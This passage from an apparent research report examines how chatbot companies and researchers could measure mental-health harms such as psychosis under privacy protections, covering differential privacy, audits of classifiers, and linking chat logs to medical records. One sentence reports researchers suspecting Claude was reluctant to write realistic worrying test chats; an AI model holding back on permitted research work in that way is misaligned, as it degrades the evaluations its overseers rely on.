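Published counts would fall within these ranges about 95% of the time. The noise makes no practical difference to the large count. For the teenagers, ε = 0.1 makes the figure useless, and the published count would have about a one in four chance of being zero or less. At ε = 1, the noise matters less than ordinary chance, since a true count that averages seven would vary from week to week with a standard deviation of about 2.6.

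OpenAI could therefore publish its main percentages with a strong privacy guarantee and lose almost nothing. The difficult choices concern small groups.

### Summaries with a guarantee

Describing conversations uses much more of the privacy allowance than counting them. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google (2025) built a version of Clio with differential privacy, described in *Urania*. The system adds noise when it groups conversations and when it measures the size of each group. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a prepared list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword totals. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords alone, so it has no private text to repeat.

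In a test on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, the system produced about 3,700 groups under the weakest privacy setting but only about 300 under the strictest. The share of topics it captured, compared with a version without privacy protection, fell from 72% to 8%. Language models that compared individual summaries usually rated the private ones higher, so a reader could easily find the results convincing without noticing how many topics were missing.

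Even the strictest setting gave fairly weak privacy protection. Each step uses some of the privacy allowance, measured by ε, and the total is about 5, so including one conversation could make a result almost 150 times as likely. A company that says it uses differential privacy reveals little about how well it protects users unless it also publishes ε.

Google has since used Urania on its own chatbot, Gemini. In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues published *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, an analysis of 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images. They kept ε at or below 0.04 for all the results combined and dropped any group with fewer than 50 conversations. They also drew the conversations at random, which added protection because nobody outside Google can know whether a particular conversation was included. They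 could still describe broad patterns. For example, nearly 80% of conversations about social media trends involved pictures of people. But they warn that the noise in their measures of users' language rules out precise comparisons.

Google could use the software from the study to publish how many Gemini conversations show signs of delusion or suicidal thinking, although the study itself was not about mental health.

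However, its guarantee would need to protect people, whereas both Google studies protect only single conversations. If someone has 250 conversations in a dataset, as the people with delusional spirals did on average, a limit of 0.04 per conversation becomes 10 for that person (250 × 0.04). Including all their conversations could then make a result up to 22,000 times as likely. Protection would be weakest for the heaviest users, who may be most at risk. Counting people instead of conversations solves this, because someone with 250 worrying conversations still adds only one to the total.

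### Rare harms disappear first

Privacy methods hide rare events and small groups first. The seven teenagers in the example would not appear under a minimum group size of 50. At a rate of 0.07%, the company would need records on about 71,000 teenagers to expect 50 cases, and far more to compare boys with girls or one country with another. Speakers of less common languages and users of small companion apps would be left out too. A reader might take a missing row to mean that nobody in that group was in trouble.

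Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't find rare behaviour, even when that behaviour has serious consequences. Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the automated privacy check for its own safety investigations, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. This is reasonable because Anthropic can't stop someone from misusing Claude without knowing which account to close. But it means the company can investigate rare harms in its data while outside researchers can't.

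Sampling makes the problem worse. If a behaviour occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000, the size of each group in Anthropic's pilot, contains about 25 examples. A researcher who finds 25 can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 1.5 per 10,000. If a second sample a year later contains 35, the increase could easily be due to chance. If the minimum group size is 50, the researcher won't see either count.

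### Larger samples, fixed tables and pooled counts

The simplest remedy is a larger sample. Ten million conversations would contain about 1,000 examples of the same behaviour, enough to estimate its rate to within about 6%. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $49, so ten million would have cost about $4,900. Long conversations cost more, but preparation and review are a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

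A company can also sample unevenly. It could include every conversation with a user under 18 but only one in 100 of the rest, then weight the results to match its real mix of users. This would give researchers many more cases involving teenagers without making the whole sample much larger.

Agreeing on fixed tables in advance would remove most of the need to review descriptions. A useful table might divide users into three age bands and three levels of use, and give the number of people with signs of psychosis in each of the nine cells, along with the total number of users. Each person belongs in only one cell, so the company can add noise to all nine counts of cases at ε = 1 without exceeding a total ε of 1. The noise in each count would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and researchers could see whether signs of psychosis were more common among heavy users.

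Repeated tables use up the allowance, because the same people may appear in each one. To keep the total for a year at ε = 1, a company could publish:

| Tables per year | ε for each table | Standard deviation of the noise in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.7 |
| 52 | 0.019 | 74 |

Weekly figures would therefore suit only large groups. For small ones, a single annual count of different people would be more accurate.

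Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, have automated much of the preparation. In their system, analysts first write down their questions. A language model works out which columns the table needs, and the software looks for categories in the conversations. Rare categories often fall below the privacy threshold, so another model proposes more from general knowledge. The software then produces an artificial table whose totals and combinations resemble the real ones. In tests on WildChat, the system's answers to questions with definite answers were correct an average of 12.7 percentage points more often than those from earlier private methods.

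A category such as "signs of mania" can therefore be in the table even if it's too rare for the software to discover, though its count will still be noisy. The method also works badly when a conversation moves through a long sequence of topics, so it would be a poor way to study how a chat about homework turns into one about suicide.

Companies that each have too few cases to publish could pool their counts. If five companion services each had 20 cases in some age group, a minimum count of 50 would prevent each from publishing its own figure, but together they could report 100. If each company adds its own noise at ε = 0.1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 32, compared with about 14 if a trusted body adds up the exact counts and adds noise once. Cryptographic methods can also combine the figures without any company revealing its own.

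Before pooling their counts, the companies would have to agree on a case definition, and someone who uses two of the services might be counted twice. A pooled figure also hides which service is the most dangerous. Pooling would therefore suit a first check of whether a rare harm exists on companion apps. A regulator could then ask each company to share its own count confidentially.

### Checking a company's count

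None of these methods shows that the company counted correctly. Differential privacy limits what a figure reveals about people, but a figure with a strong privacy guarantee can still leave out half the users. The noise added for privacy also makes errors in small counts harder for outsiders to notice. To check a count, an auditor would have to see it before the company adds the noise.

The auditor could begin by reading the code, which would show which accounts the company excludes, how it draws the sample, what the classifier's instructions are and whether the noise is large enough. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company ran that code on all the eligible data. Trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a computer's processor, could help. They can issue a signed record of the program they ran, which outsiders can check without seeing the data. Chen and colleagues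 report that one of Google's systems summarizes text inside such environments.

An auditor can't tell from code alone whether a classifier recognises psychosis, but could check by running test conversations with known correct labels through the service. Mehta (2026) tested for privacy leaks in a similar way in *CanaryBench*, planting secret strings in artificial conversations and checking whether they appeared in summaries of grouped conversations. When the summaries quoted conversations directly, strings leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. A minimum group size of 25 and automatic removal of personal details stopped all the leaks.

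To test a company's count of harm, clinicians could write 500 conversations that show signs of psychosis and 500 that only appear to, such as a novelist asking about a paranoid character. An auditor would send them from ordinary accounts through the website and the phone app, without telling the company which accounts they were. If the company's classifier flagged 400 of the first 500, its sensitivity on these tests would be 80%. If it flagged none of those sent from the phone app, the company had probably left the app out of its count. A similar gap in Facebook's data went unnoticed for two years. Afterwards, the auditor would identify the test accounts so that the company could subtract them from the count.

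Artificial chats are likely to be tidier than real ones, so a classifier may do better on them than in practice. Results from artificial chats about ordinary subjects also may not apply to chats about harmful ones. Clio sorted 94% of artificial chats on everyday topics into the right categories, but only 84% of those on worrying topics, such as dangerous medical procedures. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell partly because Claude was reluctant to write the worrying chats well.

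The best way to check a count of harm is for independent clinicians to relabel a sample of real conversations. Tamkin and colleagues did a small check of this kind themselves, reading 200 conversations, half of them flagged by Anthropic's safety software, and judging 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. Suppose a company flags 700 of a million users for signs of psychosis, and a second, more easily triggered classifier flags another 10,000. An outside team could check the count by reading a small sample of these users' conversations.

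| Users | Number | Clinicians review | Confirmed cases | Estimated cases in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the company's classifier | 700 | 200 | 120 | 420 |
| Flagged only by the second classifier | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |

The estimate is 620 cases, with a likely range of about 520 to 720. The company's figure of 700 would therefore be plausible, even though 40% of the people it flagged weren't cases. The clinicians would have reviewed 1,200 users out of a million. They would still miss anyone neither classifier flagged, and they would sometimes disagree with each other, as the clinicians who read the Human Line Project's accounts did.

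Relabelling does expose some conversations, and the people in them may be very ill. A company could ask users for permission first, but those most suspicious of being watched would probably refuse. Clinicians could also label chats that people have already donated to researchers, and the company could then run its classifier on them. The company would only have to report which chats the classifier flagged, and nobody would have to read any more private conversations. But few people with severe delusions are likely to have donated their chats, so this would test the classifier mainly on more common problems.

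## How could chat histories be linked to health outcomes?

Even if a company correctly counted every user with signs of psychosis, it wouldn't know which of them went into hospital, recovered or died. Those outcomes belong in the numerator of a harm rate, and they are mostly recorded by hospitals, clinics and coroners. Calculating the rate therefore requires those records as well as the company's usage data.

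*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, by López González, describes a young woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. Her chat logs show the chatbot telling her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Her doctors knew that she had gone days without sleep, took a prescribed stimulant and had no history of psychosis. Someone might have blamed the chatbot for everything after reading only the logs, or the stimulant after reading only the medical notes.

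UCSF and Stanford researchers plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. They hope to find patterns in the logs that predict a crisis.

Missing usage data holds back research on some harms more than others. Researchers can count dangerous replies from the logs alone. To study loneliness or dependence, they also need questionnaires, because few people go to hospital for either. To study psychosis and suicide, they also need medical and death records, which some countries already keep for their whole population. In those countries, chat data is scarcer than health records. Without such records, checking outcomes is slow. Journalists had investigated some of the people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and corroborated events in their chats, but nobody could do that for thousands of users.

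The Center for Humane Technology suggests borrowing methods from medicine, where researchers already study confidential records on a large scale. The Center's examples include the British health study UK Biobank and the FDA's Sentinel System.

### Volunteers who share both kinds of record

UK Biobank has detailed genetic, lifestyle and health information on 500,000 people, who were between 40 and 69 when they joined in 2006 to 2010, according to bne IntelliNews' *UK Biobank data breach sees participant research data listed* (2026). They also agreed to let researchers follow their health through their medical records. A chatbot study on this model could work as follows:

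1. A university or charity recruits healthy people, including heavy users, light users and people who don't use chatbots.
2. Each volunteer gives separate permission for the study to collect chat exports and to obtain medical records.
3. Software turns the chats into measures such as hours of use, late-night sessions and signs of delusion, and files them under a study number.
4. The health service supplies new diagnoses, admissions and deaths for several years.

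Researchers would get incidence rates for different levels of use, and could account for illnesses that began before the chats. They wouldn't need the companies' agreement, because users can already download their histories. Volunteers could also list every chatbot they use, say who else uses their accounts and provide their health service number. This would avoid most of the difficulty of matching chat histories to health records.

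The study's main weakness is that its results depend on who joins and who stays. Suppose the true rate of psychosis is 37.5 per 100,000 a year among heavy users and 25 among light users. If a third of the heavy users who fall ill withdraw before the study records their diagnosis, the measured rate among heavy users drops to 25 and the difference disappears. The study could reduce this problem by letting people stop sharing chats while still allowing researchers to follow their health. UK Biobank (2026) offers similar choices, and about 10,000 of its participants have asked for no further contact but still allow researchers to use their data.

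Recruiting minors is harder because studies usually need a parent's permission. A teenager who hides chats from a parent is unlikely to ask that parent to sign a form about the chats. An ethics committee might let older teenagers consent for themselves, but researchers would still need rules for what to do if they found a child in danger.

### Sending the question to the data

The Sentinel System, which provided some of the evidence on semaglutide described earlier, leaves medical records where they are. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data*, a systematic review, explains how a query works:

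1. Insurers and health-care organisations convert their records into a common format.
2. For each question from the FDA, a central office writes an analysis program.
3. Each organisation runs the program behind its own firewall.
4. The organisations return totals, which the central office combines.

Sentinel covers 500.1 million patient identifiers and 1.3 billion person-years, or an average of 2.6 years per identifier. This is short for studying an illness that develops slowly. The average is probably low partly because people who change insurers can receive a new identifier.

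In one early study, *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, 15 organisations ran the same program and returned only summaries. The study was done under the FDA's public health authority and was outside the remit of the board that normally reviews research ethics. Only the FDA has access to this network of organisations, and its authority covers medical products, which normally don't include general-purpose chatbots. A similar network for studying chatbots would therefore need a public body with its own legal power to put questions to both chatbot companies and hospitals.

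It would also have to combine information about the same person from different organisations, which Sentinel mostly avoids. *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* describes Sentinel as "horizontally partitioned", which means that each organisation holds the same kinds of information about different people. An insurer's records show which of its members took a drug and which of them later fell ill. With chatbots, the company has the records of who used the service heavily, while the hospital has the records of who fell ill.

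Separate totals from companies and hospitals can't show whether heavy chatbot use is linked to psychosis. In a region with a million adults, a company might report 50,000 heavy users, or 5% of adults, and hospitals might report 250 new cases of psychosis. Anywhere from zero to all 250 of those patients could be heavy users. If heavy use made no difference, about 12 or 13 would be.

Cryptographic methods can count the people who appear on both lists without either side revealing its list. But a useful study would also have to adjust for differences such as age and earlier illness, which makes the calculation much harder. Even on Sentinel's simpler network, human error, incompatible software and network faults can stop a distributed analysis or bias its results.

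Even a network like Sentinel sometimes needs more than totals. *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers* describes a trial on prescribing for people with Alzheimer's disease. Two insurers found suitable patients behind their own firewalls, then agreed to send individual records to a university with identifying details removed.

A simpler option would be for clinics to record chatbot use as routinely as they record smoking. Each health-care organisation would then hold data on both exposure and outcome, and Sentinel's methods would work much as they do for drugs. But the exposure data would be only patients' own estimates, which are unreliable.

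### Matching records inside a secure enclave

A third design brings the two sets of records together in a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment where approved researchers can analyse data but not take it away. A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, does the matching:

1. The chatbot company and the health service scramble identifiers they both hold, such as email addresses and dates of birth, using the same secret key. The same details always produce the same code.
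2. They send only the codes to the third party, which doesn't have the key. It finds the matches and gives each matched person a random study number.
3. The company sends the enclave its measures of chatbot use, and the health service sends diagnoses and dates. Both label their data with the study numbers.
4. Researchers analyse the combined records. Staff check every file before it leaves, and release only tables and statistical results.

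The third party never sees a chat or a diagnosis, and the researchers never see a name. The secret key is essential because without one, an attacker could scramble every possible phone number and compare the results with the codes.

If the law allowed matching without each person's consent, this design could include people who would never volunteer. But it would depend heavily on the identifiers, and chatbot companies may have only an email address, while hospitals usually rely on names, dates of birth and patient numbers. A single mistyped letter also produces a completely different code. Some methods tolerate small differences, but they give an attacker more information to exploit.

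Failing to match some people's chat histories to their health records makes a study smaller, and it can also distort the result if it happens more often in some groups than in others. Suppose heavy users develop psychosis at 1.5 times the rate of light users, but the study misses 30% of cases among heavy users and 10% among light users, perhaps because heavy users more often sign up with a spare email address. The measured ratio would be 1.17 (1.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.9).

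Shared accounts cause false links, such as a father's diagnosis being matched to his son's late-night chats. Data from one company also omits people's use of other chatbots. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes but talks to a companion app until dawn would count as a light user in a study based only on OpenAI's data. If a fifth of the apparent light users were heavy users elsewhere, a true risk ratio of 1.5 between heavy and light users would appear as 1.36. Several companies would have to take part to correct this.

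The enclave also needs stable funding. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (medConfidential, 2026) points out that Britain's new Health Data Research Service, a possible host, has funding for only five years. In the EU, researchers could get OpenAI's chat data through the Digital Services Act, but they would need separate permission for the medical data.

### How large would a study have to be?

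Even with perfect matching, psychosis is rare enough to require a very large study. For two equal groups, researchers can estimate the size with this formula:

person-years in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₀) ÷ (r₁ − r₀)²

Here r₀ is the rate among light users and r₁ the rate among heavy users. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (two-sided significance), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (power). If psychosis arises at 25 per 100,000 person-years in light users and at a 50% higher rate in heavy users, the calculation is:

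7.84 × (0.000375 + 0.00025) ÷ (0.000125)² ≈ 314,000

The study therefore needs about 314,000 person-years in each group, or 628,000 in all. Researchers would expect about 118 cases among the heavy users and 78 among the light users. If the study missed some exposure because people also used other chatbots, as in the example above, it would need about 510,000 person-years in each group.

The assumed background rate is realistic. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). The chat-history study would need about 356,000 person-years in each group at the lowest rate in that interval and about 247,000 at the highest.

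But the rates varied widely between places and methods. For psychoses not linked to mood disorders, rates were almost ten times as high in studies using population registers as in studies that counted people when they first contacted a service. That gap is far larger than the 50% difference the chatbot study is meant to detect, so researchers would have to find cases in exactly the same way among heavy and light users.

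Equal groups are also unrealistic, since heavy users are probably a small minority. If 5% of the people in the study were heavy users, it would need about 195,000 person-years of data from them and 3.7 million from everyone else. The next table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to provide enough data.

| Group | People | Time needed if half are heavy users | Time needed if 5% are heavy users |
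|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers panel of ChatGPT users | 65,689 | 9.5 years | 59 years |
| Ten British studies of young people | 300,000 | 2.1 years | 13 years |
| UK Biobank participants it can still contact | 425,000 | 1.5 years | 9 years |
| Hypothetical chatbot users with linked records | 10 million | 3 weeks | 5 months |

None of the three real groups is suitable as it stands. UK Biobank's participants are now in their mid-fifties or older, so they are probably lighter chatbot users than young adults and past the usual age for a first psychosis. *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes the ten studies as separate projects about Britain's planned social media ban for under-16s. The studies show that researchers can reach hundreds of thousands of young people with £9.3 million in total funding. But only the records of one or more companies could provide enough heavy users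 within a year or two.

Researchers would need far fewer people if they studied those already at risk. *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* combined four studies of people with early signs of other mental disorders, such as depression or bipolar disorder, and found 12.9 new cases of psychosis per 1,000 person-years. At that rate, about 6,100 person-years in each group would be enough. The estimate is very uncertain (4.3 to 38.6 per 1,000), and the four studies had only 1,051 participants in total. Results from this group also might not apply to people with no earlier symptoms, like the man in Østergaard's case report.

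Researchers could also study fewer people by starting with patients. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* identified 2,774 people with a first episode of psychosis in 17 areas of six countries over five years. Clinics in a similar network could ask new patients for their chat histories and compare them with those of other people from the same areas. If 5% of the comparison group were heavy users, detecting an odds ratio of 1.5 would take about 1,200 patients, roughly two fifths of the number in the EU-GEI study, and 4,700 other people. Exported chats would show how people had used chatbots before the illness, so the study wouldn't have to rely on their memories. But some patients would have deleted their chats, and others would be too ill or too suspicious to share them.

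### The case against linking

Linking chats to medical records could create an extremely sensitive dataset. It might show what someone told a chatbot in confidence and that they later spent a month in a psychiatric ward. A blackmailer or an abusive partner could do great harm with it. Fear of exposure might also stop people from confiding in a chatbot or, worse, seeing a doctor.

Recent events at UK Biobank show that this danger is real. In April 2026 an anonymous informant told the organisation that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings, including one for records on all 500,000 participants. The data included diagnoses but not names or addresses. The marketplace removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Nicola Byrne, who advises independently on patient confidentiality as England's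 National Data Guardian, said she was "profoundly concerned".

UK Biobank follows the Five Safes, a widely used set of principles for research with confidential data, which require safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. Several of these protections failed together. In two of the three cases, people who were not registered on a project gained access through a registered researcher's account. The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether those contained records on individuals. UK Biobank's own monitoring did not detect any of the listings.

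UK Biobank knew about the missing check. It was already buying an automated system to inspect outgoing files, and had agreed in 2025 that researchers wouldn't get family doctors' records until checks were in place. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank has since said it won't release newly linked health data until it can check what leaves the platform. An enclave for chat data should check outgoing files from its first day. This would stop most bulk copying, but it wouldn't stop someone from photographing a screen.

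Older copies are harder to control. Before 2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded UK Biobank data to their own computers, and about 1,200 projects still had such copies in April 2026. The shutdown also interrupted research. UK Biobank suspended its platform on 23 April, and University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) shows that the platform was still reopening in stages in December. A similar interruption could leave a gap in a chatbot study just as companies were changing their models.

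UK Biobank says it knows of no case in 14 years in which a researcher or other outsider identified a participant without that person's help. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who secretly identified a participant would have little reason to report it. Chats are also much more revealing than tables of diagnoses. They consist almost entirely of free text, and UK Biobank never gives researchers unedited free text from medical notes, or details such as rare occupations, because they could identify someone.

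Medical records already carry some privacy risk. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that NHS trusts had investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 of them to the privacy regulator. Like counts of chatbot harm, these figures lack a denominator, so they don't show how common breaches are. A trust that monitors access closely will also find more breaches than one that doesn't.

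There is little evidence on how many people linkage would deter. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about one in 2,700. Another 109 were undecided or hadn't replied. That is a small number after such a serious failure, but participants had volunteered for medical research and stayed in it for at least 15 years, so they are probably more trusting than most chatbot users. They also hadn't given UK Biobank their private conversations.

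Even a small deterrent effect could matter for people in crisis. Each week, 1.2 million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning. If linkage stopped one in 1,000 of them from confiding in the chatbot, 1,200 people would be affected, and some of them might not tell anyone else.

Consent therefore matters as well as security. MedConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, supports research in secure environments but complains that patients' choices about their data "are being worked around rather than honoured". Linking chats without permission would invite the same complaint, and would be hard to justify when a study of volunteers could answer the question. Volunteers may well be enough for studying common harms such as dependence. The case for including people who haven't volunteered is strongest for rare, severe harms, because the people most affected are the least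 likely to volunteer.

For many questions, the linked dataset wouldn't need to include any conversations. To learn whether psychosis is more common among heavy users, researchers would need only each person's weekly hours of use, age group, earlier diagnoses and date of illness. If they wanted to know whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion, the company could run a classifier and send the enclave a yes or no. The third party could destroy its list of matches once the study ended. A leak would still be serious, because a pattern of use and a date of admission might identify someone, but it wouldn't reveal what that person had said.

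Researchers could also measure the deterrent effect before linking records on a large scale. They could invite one random group to share only chats and another to share chats and medical records, then compare how many joined. Regular questionnaires could show whether the second group became less willing to discuss their mental health with a chatbot or a doctor.
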